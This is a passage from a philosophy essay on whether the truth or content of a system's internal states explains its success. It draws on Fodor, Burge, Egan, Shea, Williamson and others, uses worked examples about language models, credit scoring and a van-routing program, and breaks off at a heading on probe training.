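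A more basic objection is that the truth of a system's representations seems unable to explain anything if it has no effect inside the system. Under the formality condition, the system's processes cannot respond to whether its representations are true, and the screening-off result confirms this for a language model's outputs.

The weights and context explain why the model booked the 22:47, but the success happened outside the system, when the train carried the traveler home. A key opens a lock because it fits, even though the fit adds no force to the pressure of metal on metal. Similarly, the truth of s can help explain the journey without affecting any activation.

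Ramsey held, in the paper with the chicken example, that someone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered. Philosophers who follow him, called deflationists, deny that truth is a substantial property with causes and effects. Wrenn's *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* describes how one deflationist, Paul Horwich, explains a case in which Bill nods to the bartender and gets a beer. We might say that Bill wanted a beer, that he believed nodding would get him one, and that his belief was true. Horwich replaces "his belief was true" with "nodding would get him a beer," and the explanation works just as well.

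The explanation no longer includes truth, but it still includes what Bill believed. Wrenn acknowledges on deflationists' behalf that they too need some theory of content. So a defender of the success argument can drop the claim that truth is a cause and still explain success by content.

Bill's getting his beer is a single success. Wrenn distinguishes this from systematic success, where many actions that draw on the same stock of beliefs tend to succeed. Explaining each success separately may not explain the pattern. Wrenn compares this to answering someone who asks why a population has a certain ratio of males to females by explaining why each male is male and each female is female.

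Horwich tries to explain the pattern by saying that beliefs about how to get things are more likely to be true if people infer them from true premises. Wrenn finds two claims in this. The first is that conclusions from true premises are more often true than false, and the second is that they are more often true than conclusions from false premises. Only the second would make truth the explanation for success, and Horwich doesn't argue for it.

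False beliefs can be useful. A model that wrongly represents every train as leaving five minutes early will get more of its users to the platform on time. So premise 4 is an empirical claim that researchers would have to test case by case, by making a true state false and seeing whether the success rate falls.

Wrenn also presents defenders of wide content with a dilemma. On many theories, a belief is about whatever caused it in the right way, perhaps long ago, but success now depends on what the belief does now. If a freak disk error produced a model with exactly the same weights as ours, it would book the same trains and get the same people home, although no railway had any part in its history. Success semantics avoids this problem by defining truth through success, but then, as Wrenn says, it explains truth by success rather than success by truth.

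The explanation is less circular than that suggests. Whyte's definition uses everything that s would lead the model to do, given any request, but it does not settle whether the last train left at 22:47 tonight. So we do learn something when we hear that the traveler got home because s was true, but it is a fact about the railway.

### Using other systems as evidence

A second argument for truth conditions comes from Hartry Field's *Mental Representation* (1978), Stephen Schiffer's *Truth and the Theory of Content* (1981), and Brian Loar's *Mind and Meaning* (1981). All three philosophers agreed with the solipsist that internal roles could explain what a person does, but they thought we also attribute truth conditions to beliefs because we use other people's beliefs as evidence about the world. If a colleague comes in from outside and believes it is raining, her internal states alone can explain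 why she is carrying an umbrella. But we can also use her belief to learn that it is raining, provided we know that the belief is true when it rains and that she is usually right about the weather.

The inference needs a link between the belief and a condition in the world, and an estimate of

P(p | she believes that p)

for beliefs of that kind.

A user deciding whether to rely on a model's answer is in the same position. Suppose she has checked 40 of its answers about train times and 40 about restaurant hours, and found 38 and 22 right, respectively. If its answers now give 22:47 for the last train and eleven for a noodle bar's closing time, she should trust the train time but phone the bar to check.

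She may never have seen either sentence before, so she can't know how often those exact strings have been right. Her record covers answers about trains and answers about restaurants. She can sort these answers and mark them right or wrong only because she knows what they are about and what would make them true. If she is in New South Wales and the answer is about the Newcastle in England, a record of correct answers won't help her.

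This seems to me a sound argument that the model's sentences have truth conditions, but it doesn't show that its activations do. The user reads the sentences as ordinary English, and their meaning may come entirely from the people whose writing the model learned from. She needn't suppose that any activation is about trains. Only someone who wants to use the activations as evidence, such as a researcher reading them with a probe, needs to say which conditions in the world they correspond to. Field, Schiffer and Loar would have accepted this limit, since a theory of evidence could use truth conditions while psychologists still explained behavior without them.

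### Seeing and reaching

Tyler Burge argued that psychologists already use wide content in their explanations. His main example in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986) was the neuroscientist David Marr's widely admired computational theory of vision. Marr wanted to know how the visual system works out the shapes and distances of things from patterns of light on the retinas. The light alone doesn't determine them. For example, to judge depth from two eyes, the system has to match points in the left image with points in the right, and many matchings are possible. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio assumed that each point belongs to one place on one surface, and that surfaces are mostly smooth. These assumptions rule out nearly all the wrong matchings, and they work because the world is mostly made of solid things with smooth surfaces.

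Burge argued that such a theory identifies visual states by what normally causes them. Suppose thin shadows normally cause one of Ann's visual states, which represents them as shadows. Occasionally a crack of the same width causes it, and she mistakes the crack for a shadow. In another possible world, where light behaves differently, her duplicate has the same retinal patterns and brain processes, but cracks normally cause them. Burge thinks the duplicate sees cracks and represents them as cracks. The theory therefore attributes different content to the two women even though they match internally.

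Gabriel Segal replied, in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989), that Marr's theory gives no reason to treat the two women differently. If neither can tell cracks from shadows, we should say that both represent a thin dark mark, which could be either. This content is the same for internal duplicates, so it is narrow by the usual test.

Frances Egan replies instead that Marr's theory specifies a mathematical function from light intensities to further numbers, and that the visual system would compute the same function in any surroundings. Talk of edges and surfaces helps us see why computing this function is useful in our surroundings. On her view, this content is part of how the theory is presented and does not identify the visual system's states.

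Egan's reply fits language models well, since we know for certain that a model computes a fixed function from its context to probabilities. But Burge still has a point about success. Someone who knows only the function a visual system computes can't explain why it gives the right depth in a room full of furniture and the wrong depth in a snowstorm, where the points don't lie on smooth surfaces. She has to mention the furniture and the snow, but it doesn't follow that she has to mention what the visual states represent.

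Christopher Peacocke tried to close this gap in *Externalist Explanation* (1993). He claimed that relational states explain relational facts. When a woman reaches for a glass on the table, her internal states can explain why her muscles contract and why her hand moves 40 centimeters forward. But we may also want to know why her hand moves toward the glass, which is a fact about her hand and the glass. Peacocke's explanation is that she sees where the glass is, which is a relation between her and her surroundings. The explanation also implies that if the glass had been further to the left, she would have reached further to the left.

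We can say the same of the model in the office. It deleted the spare copy of the accounts, and if the copy had been in a different folder, the model would have deleted it there, because the folder listing in its context would have changed too. A description of the one string it produced leaves out what it would have done in that case. We can work out from the function f how the output would change with the listing, but we need facts about the server to work out how the listing would change with the file's location. Peacocke's opponents say that these two facts, taken separately, explain the whole pattern, and Timothy Williamson has argued that they don't.

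### Why Fodor changed his mind

Fodor had argued against explanations of this kind in 1980, but by *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he thought wide content was all the content psychologists needed. He still believed that thinking was computing and that computation responded only to form, but he gave up the assumption that psychological laws must treat internal duplicates alike.

Fodor had wanted narrow content because of two kinds of case, those like Twin Earth and Oedipus. He now argued that psychologists could treat both as exceptions. Laws outside basic physics hold only when other things are equal, so they can have exceptions as long as these are rare.

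He thought Twin Earth cases don't happen. As far as chemists know, nothing could be like water in every ordinary respect without being H₂O. A psychological law about people who want water doesn't have to cover people who want XYZ, because there are none. Some people can't tell elms from beeches, but they can use a botanist, much as they might use an instrument, to keep their thoughts about elms connected to elms.

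Cases like Oedipus happen, but Fodor used the success argument to show that they are unusual. He argued that people usually know the identities that matter to their plans, because otherwise they would hardly ever get what they wanted. When exceptions occur, psychologists can explain them by the form of the thoughts. Oedipus had two inner representations of one woman and didn't know that both were of her.

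Fodor also favored wide content because he thought it offered the best hope of explaining content in terms that natural scientists could accept. He had come to think that what a thought is about depends on lawful connections between thoughts and things, such as whatever makes the presence of a dog cause DOG-thoughts, and content that depends on such connections is wide. Formal processes could still implement laws about wide content, because form and wide content reliably go together in the actual world.

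This defense is much weaker for language models. It depends on duplicates with different wide contents being absent or extremely rare, but every popular model has thousands of copies running in different places. The two travelers who asked about Newcastle are an everyday case that requires no exotic chemistry. An argument that wide content explains what models achieve therefore has to allow for such cases.

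### Tasks that training has stabilized

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is the fullest recent attempt to show how content explains success. For Shea, producing some outcome is a system's task, or function, if the system produces it robustly, from different inputs and in different circumstances, and if natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival stabilized it, or someone designed the system to produce it. An internal state then represents the condition whose connection with that state directly explains how the system performs the task. Whether the state is correct therefore helps explain whether the system succeeds or fails.

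The theory offers an answer to a problem Fodor raised for theories like his own. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when there is a dog, but sometimes also when there is a horse in bad light. Something has to make it represent dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that counting correlations can't settle which it represents, because the state correlates with both. The theory appeals instead to the state's function. If that function is to help a person find the family dog, reacting to a horse is an error.

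Landau and Keren also describe how Shea handles Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so at first his states have no settled content. He acquires content as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. This account suits artificial systems, which have learned but not evolved. It also gives Shea a reply to Wrenn. The file that a disk error produced would get people home just as well as our model, but only our model got its weights through a process that favored getting things right. That process explains why the model's states match the railway so well.

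What counts as such a task for a trained model depends on which outcomes its training favored. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and this favors weights that give a high probability to the next token. The model can do this in billions of contexts, so predicting text clearly qualifies. But this task concerns what people write, so if most of the text gives an outdated departure time, a model that predicts the outdated time has done its task well. A connection between the model's states and people's writing directly explains its success, and the trains matter only because people write about them. On Shea's account, then, a model with no further training might represent mostly facts about text, although information about the world would often help it predict the text.

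Later training can add tasks that reach further. Suppose developers hire people to rate the model's answers about trains:

- If the raters check each answer against the timetable, training favors true answers, and giving the right departure time becomes a task.
- If they reward whatever sounds right, training favors sounding right.

If a coding model is rewarded only when a program runs correctly, its task involves the program, regardless of what any rater thinks of it. Designers' intentions also help determine a model's task. A company that builds a model to tell travelers when their trains leave has given it that function, so an answer that pleases a rater but strands a traveler is a failure.

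So Shea's theory allows wide content in language models, but we can't infer that content from a model's success alone. We have to know what its training rewarded. The sources of function can also conflict, as when designers want true answers but raters reward plausible ones. A state could then be correct for one task and incorrect for the other, and Shea's definition doesn't determine which task the researcher should care about.

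### Credit scores and training history

Shea connects content to training through the tasks that training rewards. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, connect them more directly. They imagine that a bank denies Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and the list of some 100,000 integers that describes her. It also lets her watch the calculation. But when she points to a neuron in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number represents about her, the bank can't answer.

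Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. They compare her to someone who wants to know why money is valuable and examines a banknote under a microscope, from its atoms up to its threads. The note's value depends on how people use it, so no magnification will reveal it. They hold that the content of an AI system's output similarly depends on its history and on the people around it.

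The computations of some programs show what their outputs mean. For example, a program might try dividing 5009 by every smaller number from 2 upward, find that none divides it evenly, and print "5009 is a prime number". This checks exactly what it takes to be prime. A neural network's computations don't explain what its outputs mean in this way. Cappelen and Dever complain that much interpretability work looks for such an explanation anyway, and they think this work assumes that a system's computations determine its content. One example they give is feature visualization, which tries to find out what a part of a network represents by producing images that activate it strongly.

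Cappelen and Dever's alternative adapts Saul Kripke's account of names. According to Kripke, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and later speakers can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. SmartCredit has never named anything and does not intend to use words as others do. But its programmers gave it the files of past borrowers, labeled "high risk" or "low risk," and training adjusted its weights until its outputs matched the labels. They propose that this anchors its outputs to the property of being high risk, much as the naming anchors the name to the baby.

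Cappelen and Dever admit that the details are unsettled. Suppose a programmer labels borrowers by whether they defaulted, but mislabels three of them, A, B and C. It isn't obvious whether SmartCredit's output then means "high risk" or "high risk, or one of A, B and C." Cappelen and Dever recommend settling such questions by choosing the theory of content that gives the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. This presumably favors "high risk," since a bank learns little from the longer description.

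In their story, the bank first tells Lucie that the training labels are scores human credit assessors gave to past applicants. In Pat's version, the labels record who defaulted. If the assessors were biased against fans of French film, a system trained on their scores could match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about risk. We can call its output a mistake only if the output's content is risk, rather than what an assessor would say. The same choice arises between true answers and answers that please a rater.

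Cappelen and Dever apply their theory to outputs and leave internal states for later work, so it doesn't yet support the success argument, which concerns the states behind a system's actions. Their complaint about interpretability also goes too far. They first say that internal states may partly fix content, but they end by saying that looking inside a system can't reveal content at all and won't make AI explainable. Lucie also wanted to know whether following some fans of French film on Twitter had counted against her. To find out, someone has to change the relevant inputs or activations and see whether the score changes. Knowing that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk isn't enough. Landau and Keren more reasonably hold that what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, which makes interpretability research necessary for finding content.

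Cappelen and Dever finally consider a critic who wants to do without content. Suppose a system blinks a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. The critic says we can treat the blink as good evidence of a stop sign without deciding what, if anything, it means. This argument keeps the appeal to reliability but drops truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't know what the system detects. It may respond to a complicated pattern of pixels that most of the stop signs in its training photographs happened to share. Researchers have shown that a few strips of tape, or changes too small for a person to see, can make such systems misclassify images. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we aren't justified in assuming that the link between blinks and stop signs will hold for new photographs.

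The worry about reliability is fair, but attributing content doesn't remove it. If training history makes the blink mean "stop sign," a blink at a taped-over speed limit sign is an error, but we still don't know how often such errors will occur. To find out, both the critic and the believer in content would have to test the system on new photographs, under the conditions in which people will use it, and count the errors. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a good enough theory of this kind of evidence would turn out to be a theory of content, but the critic can reasonably wait for an argument before accepting this.

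## The case for internal states plus facts about the world, without content

The critic with the blinking light wanted to rely on the link between blinks and stop signs without deciding what a blink meant. A third position extends this idea to everything a system does. Its defenders explain outputs by internal states, as solipsists do, and explain outcomes by adding ordinary facts about the system's surroundings. They don't need to say what the internal states are about.

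A story from *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* shows how such an explanation might work. Jones is watching television with a lottery ticket in his hand. The announcer reads out the number on his ticket as the winning number, and Jones rushes to the phone to claim his prize. If the announcer had read out that number by mistake, Jones would still have rushed to the phone, but the lottery commission wouldn't have paid him. Jones's internal states explain why he rushes to the phone. To explain whether he gets the money, we also need to know which number the commission drew. Together, these seem to leave nothing for the truth of his belief to explain.

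The success argument holds that regular success requires wide content. The conjunction reply is that an outcome follows from the internal state and the state of the world together, so truth adds nothing to the explanation. Horwich's treatment of Bill and his beer also dropped truth, but it still mentioned what Bill believed. The conjunction reply drops content too, so its defenders must describe internal states without content and explain why those states suit the world so often. Stich worked on the first problem and Egan on the second.

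### Stich's syntactic theory

In the syntactic theory that Stich proposed in 1983, a psychologist does three things:

1. She picks a set of abstract formulas, with formal relations among them.
2. She supposes that each person has internal states that help cause behavior, and that these states map onto the formulas. The mapping can differ from person to person, so one formula may correspond to quite different patterns of neurons in two brains.
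3. She states her laws in terms of the formulas. For example, if one formula follows from two others by some rule, people in the two corresponding states might tend to go into the third.

The formulas don't have to mean anything. They work as labels, like the numbers on football shirts that let a commentator describe who passed to whom. No one can find a state's formula by examining that state alone, because which formula it is assigned depends on how it interacts with other states.

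Stich distinguishes two standards for giving states in different people the same formula. Skinny syntax requires only that the states interact with other internal states in the same way. Fat syntax requires that they also have the same links to stimuli and behavior. He always meant fat syntax, and he argues that it divides states more finely than narrow content does. If a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room, both come to believe it. Their beliefs have the same narrow content, as Stich assigns it. But Stich could also have formed that belief by seeing or hearing a cat, and Keller couldn't have, so their states differ in fat syntax.

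Stich uses the example against narrow content, which he thinks is too coarse to state many of the true laws of psychology. But some regularities need the coarser grouping. If Stich and Keller both hate cats, both will leave the room, and a psychologist who uses fat syntax needs a separate law to explain each departure. Egan (1989) argued more generally that content-based theories readily explain many regularities in behavior that syntactic theories seem unable to explain.

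Stich also thought the theory fit poorly with connectionist models, the artificial neural networks from which language models descend. But defenders of the conjunction reply do not need his formulas. They only need some way to identify a state by its causes and effects, and they can identify a pattern in a model's activations this way if its causes and effects are regular.

In 1978, Stich granted that internal properties and relations to the world jointly determine ordinary beliefs. But he doubted that the internal part would itself be a belief, since it might have no reference and be neither true nor false. He presented this as a difficulty for anyone who hoped to build a science out of beliefs. Defenders of the conjunction reply should keep his view of the internal part. They use it as the basis for a method that explains behavior by citing content-free internal states and, separately,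 facts about the world.

### Egan's gloss

Egan's reading of Marr's theory as the specification of a mathematical function belongs to a general account of cognitive science. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, adds a second example, Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's model of how people reach for things. According to the model, the brain first works out where the hand is from signals about the joints and muscles, and where the target is from the retina and the position of the eyes and head. It then subtracts one location from the other:

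target − hand = difference.

If the cup is at (30, 40) on a grid and the hand is at (10, 15), the difference is (20, 25). A further computation turns that difference into changes in joint angles.

A sailor could use the same subtraction to find buried treasure, given the distance and bearing from his home port to the treasure and to his ship. The function itself concerns neither cups nor treasure. Egan says that the mechanism's states represent the function's numerical inputs and outputs. She calls this mathematical content and considers it essential to the theory. She considers cognitive content, such as "the cup is over there," optional.

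Subtracting pairs of numbers doesn't by itself explain how anyone picks up a cup. The subtraction helps only if the numbers vary in the right way with the positions of the cup and the hand. So Egan includes facts about the normal environment in the theory, such as reliable correlations between internal structures and things at a distance. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she calls these facts the ecological component. She holds that the function and the ecological component together are enough to explain success. She treats cognitive content as a gloss, a less formal description that connects the theory to what we wanted to know in the first place, such as how people find their cups.

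Egan uses a story about a textbook to show how much the gloss depends on its audience. A visual mechanism called Visua helps creatures on Earth to see because its states vary with edges, and the leading textbook says that it represents edges. On Twin Earth, light behaves differently, so the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows instead, which also helps the creatures there to see. An editor wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows," a category that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers dislike the new word and need an appendix to relate edgedows to the edges they wanted to understand. Both editions describe the same mechanism computing the same function.

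An edgedow isn't narrow content, because on a third planet the mechanism might track something else. Egan claims that scientists choose among such descriptions partly for convenience. What counts as an error also depends partly on our interests. In dim light Visua may respond to a shadow as it usually responds to an edge. It is still computing its usual function, but we call the result a mistake because it doesn't help with the task we are interested in. Similarly, an out-of-date answer of 22:47 is a mistake relative to the task of telling people when trains leave.

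Egan's view handles copies better than Fodor's later defense of wide content, which depended on duplicates in different surroundings being rare. If two travelers ask two copies of a model the same question about Newcastle, one account of the function covers both copies, and the facts about each traveler's surroundings are added separately.

Many of Egan's critics think she gives up content too easily. One of her arguments concerns toads and frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. The relevant state of a frog's brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things, and she thinks that what we are trying to explain determines which of these we say it represents. Orlandi (2026) replies in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book, that our inability to say exactly what the state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing. Orlandi seems right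 about this, since hills exist even though nobody can say exactly where one ends. But the conjunction reply relies only on Egan's other claim, that plain facts about a mechanism and its environment are enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds, and not on the argument about frogs.

### A router and a bridge

A small numerical example illustrates that claim. A company uses a router, a program that plans routes for its vans. One of its internal states, S, is either "open" or "closed." When S is "open," the router sends a van across a certain bridge, and when S is "closed," it sends the van by a longer route. The actual state of the bridge, W, is also either open or closed. A trip succeeds if the van takes the quickest route available. Drivers ignore their directions on 5 percent of trips, so some trips fail despite good directions and others succeed despite bad ones.

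| S | W | How often | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| open | closed | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| closed | open | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| closed | closed | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Suppose we know only S. It is "open" on 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 of trips, and on 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 of those the bridge really is open. So

P(success | S = open) = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725.

When S is "closed," the bridge really is closed on 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 of trips, which gives

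P(success | S = closed) = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725.

The company's overall success rate is also 0.725, so knowing S doesn't help us predict whether a trip will succeed, even though S determines which route the router prints. A solipsist could predict every output of the router and still predict its successes no better than someone who knew nothing about its internal states.

The state of the bridge alone helps a little. The chance of success is about 0.79 when the bridge is open and 0.65 when it is closed. Knowing both S and W is far better, since the chance is then either 0.95 or 0.05. If we know both, being told that S is true adds nothing:

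P(success | S, W, S is true) = P(success | S, W).

This is the conjunction reply in numbers. But the single fact that S is true does just as well as the pair. It raises the chance of success to 0.95, and after that it makes no difference whether S and the bridge are both open or both closed:

P(success | S is true, S, W) = P(success | S is true).

So we can't conclude from the probabilities that truth is idle. If a fact were idle whenever it was redundant given something else, S and W would also be idle once we knew that S was true.

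The case for explaining behavior by internal states plus facts about the world has to rest on causes. The internal state S makes the router print a route, the driver follows it, and a barrier either stops the van or doesn't. That description includes every event in the journey. If we also say that S was true, we describe how S fits the facts about the world, but we don't add another event.

The defender of the success argument asked something harder, though, which was why a system's outputs suit its surroundings so often. S and the bridge agree on 75 percent of trips. If S and W were each open as often as before but had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on

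0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51

of trips, and the success rate would fall from 0.725 to about 0.51. The router does better than this because something makes S vary with the bridge. Perhaps the council publishes its closures and the router downloads them every morning, missing any that happen later in the day. This is the kind of fact that Egan puts in the ecological component. It explains the pattern as well as the single trips, and it mentions only the council, the download and the bridge.

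### What truth adds

Truth still gives a shorter description than internal states paired with facts about the world. Suppose a route has ten bridges, the router has a separate state for each, and a trip goes well only if all ten states are true. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of internal states and bridge conditions, and in 1,024 of them every state is true. A dispatcher who wants to know which trips will go well can use "all ten states are true" instead of a list of those 1,024 combinations.

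The description also applies to different routers. One company's router may store a 1 when the bridge is open, while a competitor's stores a 1 when it is closed. A third may list only closed bridges and treat all others as open. A rule written in terms of the stored values has to change from router to router, but all three routers do well when their stored information about the bridge is true.

Stich could group the first two routers without mentioning truth, because he allows each system its own mapping from states to formulas. But suppose one router gets its information from a camera and another from the council's written notices. The generalization about truth covers both routers, but their states differ in fat syntax because they have different links to stimuli, just as Stich's belief about the cat differs from Helen Keller's.

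However, we can't say that S is true until we have matched its values with conditions of the bridge. The labels "open" and "closed" did this without our noticing. If we call the values 1 and 0 instead, we need a mapping m from values to conditions:

m(1) = the bridge is open, m(0) = the bridge is closed.

"S is true" then means that W = m(S). The probabilities don't make this mapping the right one. We could reverse it, mapping 1 to a closed bridge and 0 to an open one. S would then be true on 25 percent of trips, and S being false would predict success exactly as well as S being true did before.

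The first mapping is better because of how the router uses S. When S is 1, the router sends vans over the bridge, and those trips go well when the bridge is open. Egan can accept these facts, since they concern only S's causes and effects and which trips go well, and say that "1 means open" is a gloss on them. A believer in content can reply that if these facts determine which mapping is better, the choice isn't a matter of convenience. A description that is short, applies to many different systems and predicts what they will achieve looks like a description of something real, even if simpler facts make it true, just as scientists still consider temperature real although they can explain it by the motion of molecules.

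Orlandi thinks a realist should press a similar question, namely why the mapping works so well. For the router, Egan has a good answer: S usually varies with the bridge, and the router uses S in a way that succeeds when the two agree. Orlandi prefers to answer that the system's states really have content. If having content amounts to being connected to the world and used in this way, the two answers give the same account of every trip the van makes. They differ over whether the connection and the use should be called "content."

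The conjunction theorist may already have used content without admitting it. A reader of Egan's summary asked how a scientist could pick out the correlations that matter without first interpreting the internal states. Egan replied that the scientist starts with an ability to be explained, looks for things in the environment that correlate with its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track. The reader answered that calling something an ability to catch prey already interprets it. Egan agreed that we describe such abilities in terms of what creatures see or know, but denied that the explanation must use those terms.

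Her reply works better for the router than for the frog. We can say that a van took the quickest usable route without supposing that anything represents anything. We can describe many things people want from a model in the same way, such as getting travelers home or freeing disk space without losing the accounts. But explaining why a model's answers about trains are usually true assumes that the answers can be true or false, so at least the answers must have content.

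Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a related problem. They are uneasy with Egan's view that internal structures are real but their content depends on our purposes. Egan's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* quotes them as saying that experimenters find the relevant structures by looking for neural signals that correlate with whatever they take the content to be. If so, we might need content before we could find S. Egan answers that a cue or a stimulus is one of the "objective determinants of content, not content itself." This seems fair. An electrician can find the wire to the porch light by flipping the switch, without thinking that the wire is about the light.

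So the conjunction reply works if the success argument was supposed to show that any explanation without content must leave out a cause, but not against the weaker claim that content gives us the most general explanation. To answer the weaker claim, a defender of the reply has to show that a description of causes and uses would be just as general. Egan says that it would be, and that "true" is a convenient abbreviation for that description.

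### States that do not factor

The conjunction reply divides an explanation into an inner part and an outer part. In his 1978 paper, Stich likewise calls knowing a hybrid of a purely psychological state, such as believing, and further facts, such as the truth of the belief. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowing doesn't divide this way and that it explains some actions better than any such combination.

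Williamson's best-known example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. Williamson thinks it is reasonable to explain this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief about it is a worse explanation. Perhaps someone had told him that the diamond was under the bed, when the only diamond in the house was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would then have been true, but he might have given up after looking under the bed. People are less likely to give up knowledge than true belief in the face of new evidence, so knowledge makes an all-night search more probable.

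Williamson also has a test for whether a condition is a conjunction of an inner condition and an outer one. If it is, then whenever it holds in two cases, it must also hold in a case that combines the inside of the first with the outside of the second. Knowing fails this test. Suppose Smith and Brown both tell a woman that someone rigged an election. In the first case, Smith is reliable and she trusts only Smith. In the second, only Brown is reliable and she trusts only Brown. She knows about the election in both cases. But if she trusts only Smith when only Brown is reliable, her belief is true but isn't knowledge, because she relies on an unreliable source.

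The truth of S fails this test as well. S is true when it is set to "open" and the bridge is open, or when it is set to "closed" and the bridge is closed. If S is set to "open" as in the first case but the bridge is closed as in the second, S is false, and the router sends a van toward a closed bridge. So even in a program with one bit of memory, truth can't be split into an inner condition and a separate outer one.

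Yet S and the bridge together determine whether S is true, since it is true when both are open or both are closed. A condition can depend only on two things without being a conjunction. Despite its name, the conjunction reply needs only this kind of dependence. It explains each trip by an internal state and a fact about the world, and both can differ from one successful trip to another.

An internalist can answer the burglar example in the same way. Suppose two burglars have the same internal states and break into identical houses, each with a diamond in the same drawer. Each heard about the diamond from a dealer in stolen goods, but one dealer had seen it and the other made up a story that happened to be true. So the first burglar knows there is a diamond and the second doesn't. They will still open the same drawers in the same order and search for the same length of time. Once we hold the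 burglar's internal state and the house fixed, knowledge makes no difference to the search. Knowledge predicts the search better than true belief does because people who know things usually have better evidence, and what they find later is less likely to conflict with that evidence.

Williamson can reply that nobody has a complete description of a burglar's brain and the contents of every drawer, and that such a description would cover only one burglary. "He knew there was a diamond" covers burglars with very different evidence in very different houses. The internalist might look for something in between, such as "he was in a state that an empty drawer wouldn't change." But her description explains less the more it relies on the search that the state produces, and "he was in a state that keeps people searching all night" only restates what she was trying to explain.

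This is less of a problem for a language model searching a company's archive for a missing invoice. If its context contains a note that the invoice is in the March folder, the model may stop after checking that folder. If the context contains an index that lists the invoice without its folder, the model may keep searching. Researchers can save the context, change the note and run the search again, so they can describe what keeps the model searching without referring to the search. Williamson's point about generality still applies, because many different contexts would keep the model searching.

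### Behavior in many settings

Philosophers and scientists who study language models could also set inner states aside for a while and look at what the models do, as Friedman and Duede (2026) recommend in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Friedman and Duede are responding to researchers who follow programs like the one Chalmers proposed and look inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. These researchers typically list what a belief does, find an internal state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief.

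Friedman and Duede worry most that states other than belief could meet the same conditions. A hiker may treat the ice on a pond as too thin to walk on without believing that it is. She accepts this for the purposes of her walk, and might decide differently if more were at stake. A belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes, while acceptance varies with the stakes. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could pick up either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

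They borrow their approach from a 2017 paper in which John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint about neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They also described research on fish that navigate with weak electric fields. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. When the scientists watched the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce signals over a narrow area. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

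Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as a conversation. Researchers can vary it by changing the model's training or fixed instructions, the prompts, the tools the model can use, or how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Changing the training alters the model's weights, which a solipsist would count as part of the system. The behavior to record is what the model does in the conversation, including what it asserts, what it asks, and which tools it calls.

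Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models about moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, tried to persuade one another, or researched and read about it. When the researchers repeated the question and the choice, both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. Geng and colleagues called this a change in belief, but they measured it by the models' answers and tool calls. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report the whole result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

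Peiqi Sui and colleagues found that hallucinated outputs, in which a model makes things up, read measurably more like stories than its other outputs. A user could therefore check an answer more carefully when it has an unusually strong narrative, without knowing anything about the model's activations. But someone first had to decide which outputs were made up, and that depends on what the sentences mean and what the facts are. Classifying outputs as assertions or questions also depends on meaning. So this kind of research still relies on the content of what a model writes, even if it leaves out the content of the model's internal states.

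Friedman and Duede still think treating a model as having beliefs might be useful if it helps people shape the model's behavior. They expect to combine behavioral tests with tools for looking inside the model. They ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. They also accept that good behavior in one setting doesn't guarantee good behavior in another, and they think slow progress is appropriate when so much is at stake.

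That caution has a drawback, which looking inside the router can reduce. Suppose the company tests its router for a month in which the council's notices happen to be right every day. It would see a success rate of about 95 percent, but no trips made when a notice was wrong. An engineer who had found S in the router's memory, and had seen that it changes with the notices and determines the route, could predict that a mistaken notice would send vans to a closed bridge. She would need to know how S works and whether the bridge was open, but she would not need to settle what S means.

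## What interpretability experiments attribute to a model

The engineer could easily find S in the router's memory because S was a single value in a program that somebody had written. Training produces the program that a language model runs, so researchers who want to find the model's counterpart of S have to search through thousands of activations at every layer. They often report their findings as claims about content, for instance that the model represents the truth of a sentence, the state of a game board or a famous bridge. They reach these claims by combining measurements from inside the model with facts from outside it, and how they combine them depends on the method.

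### Training a probe

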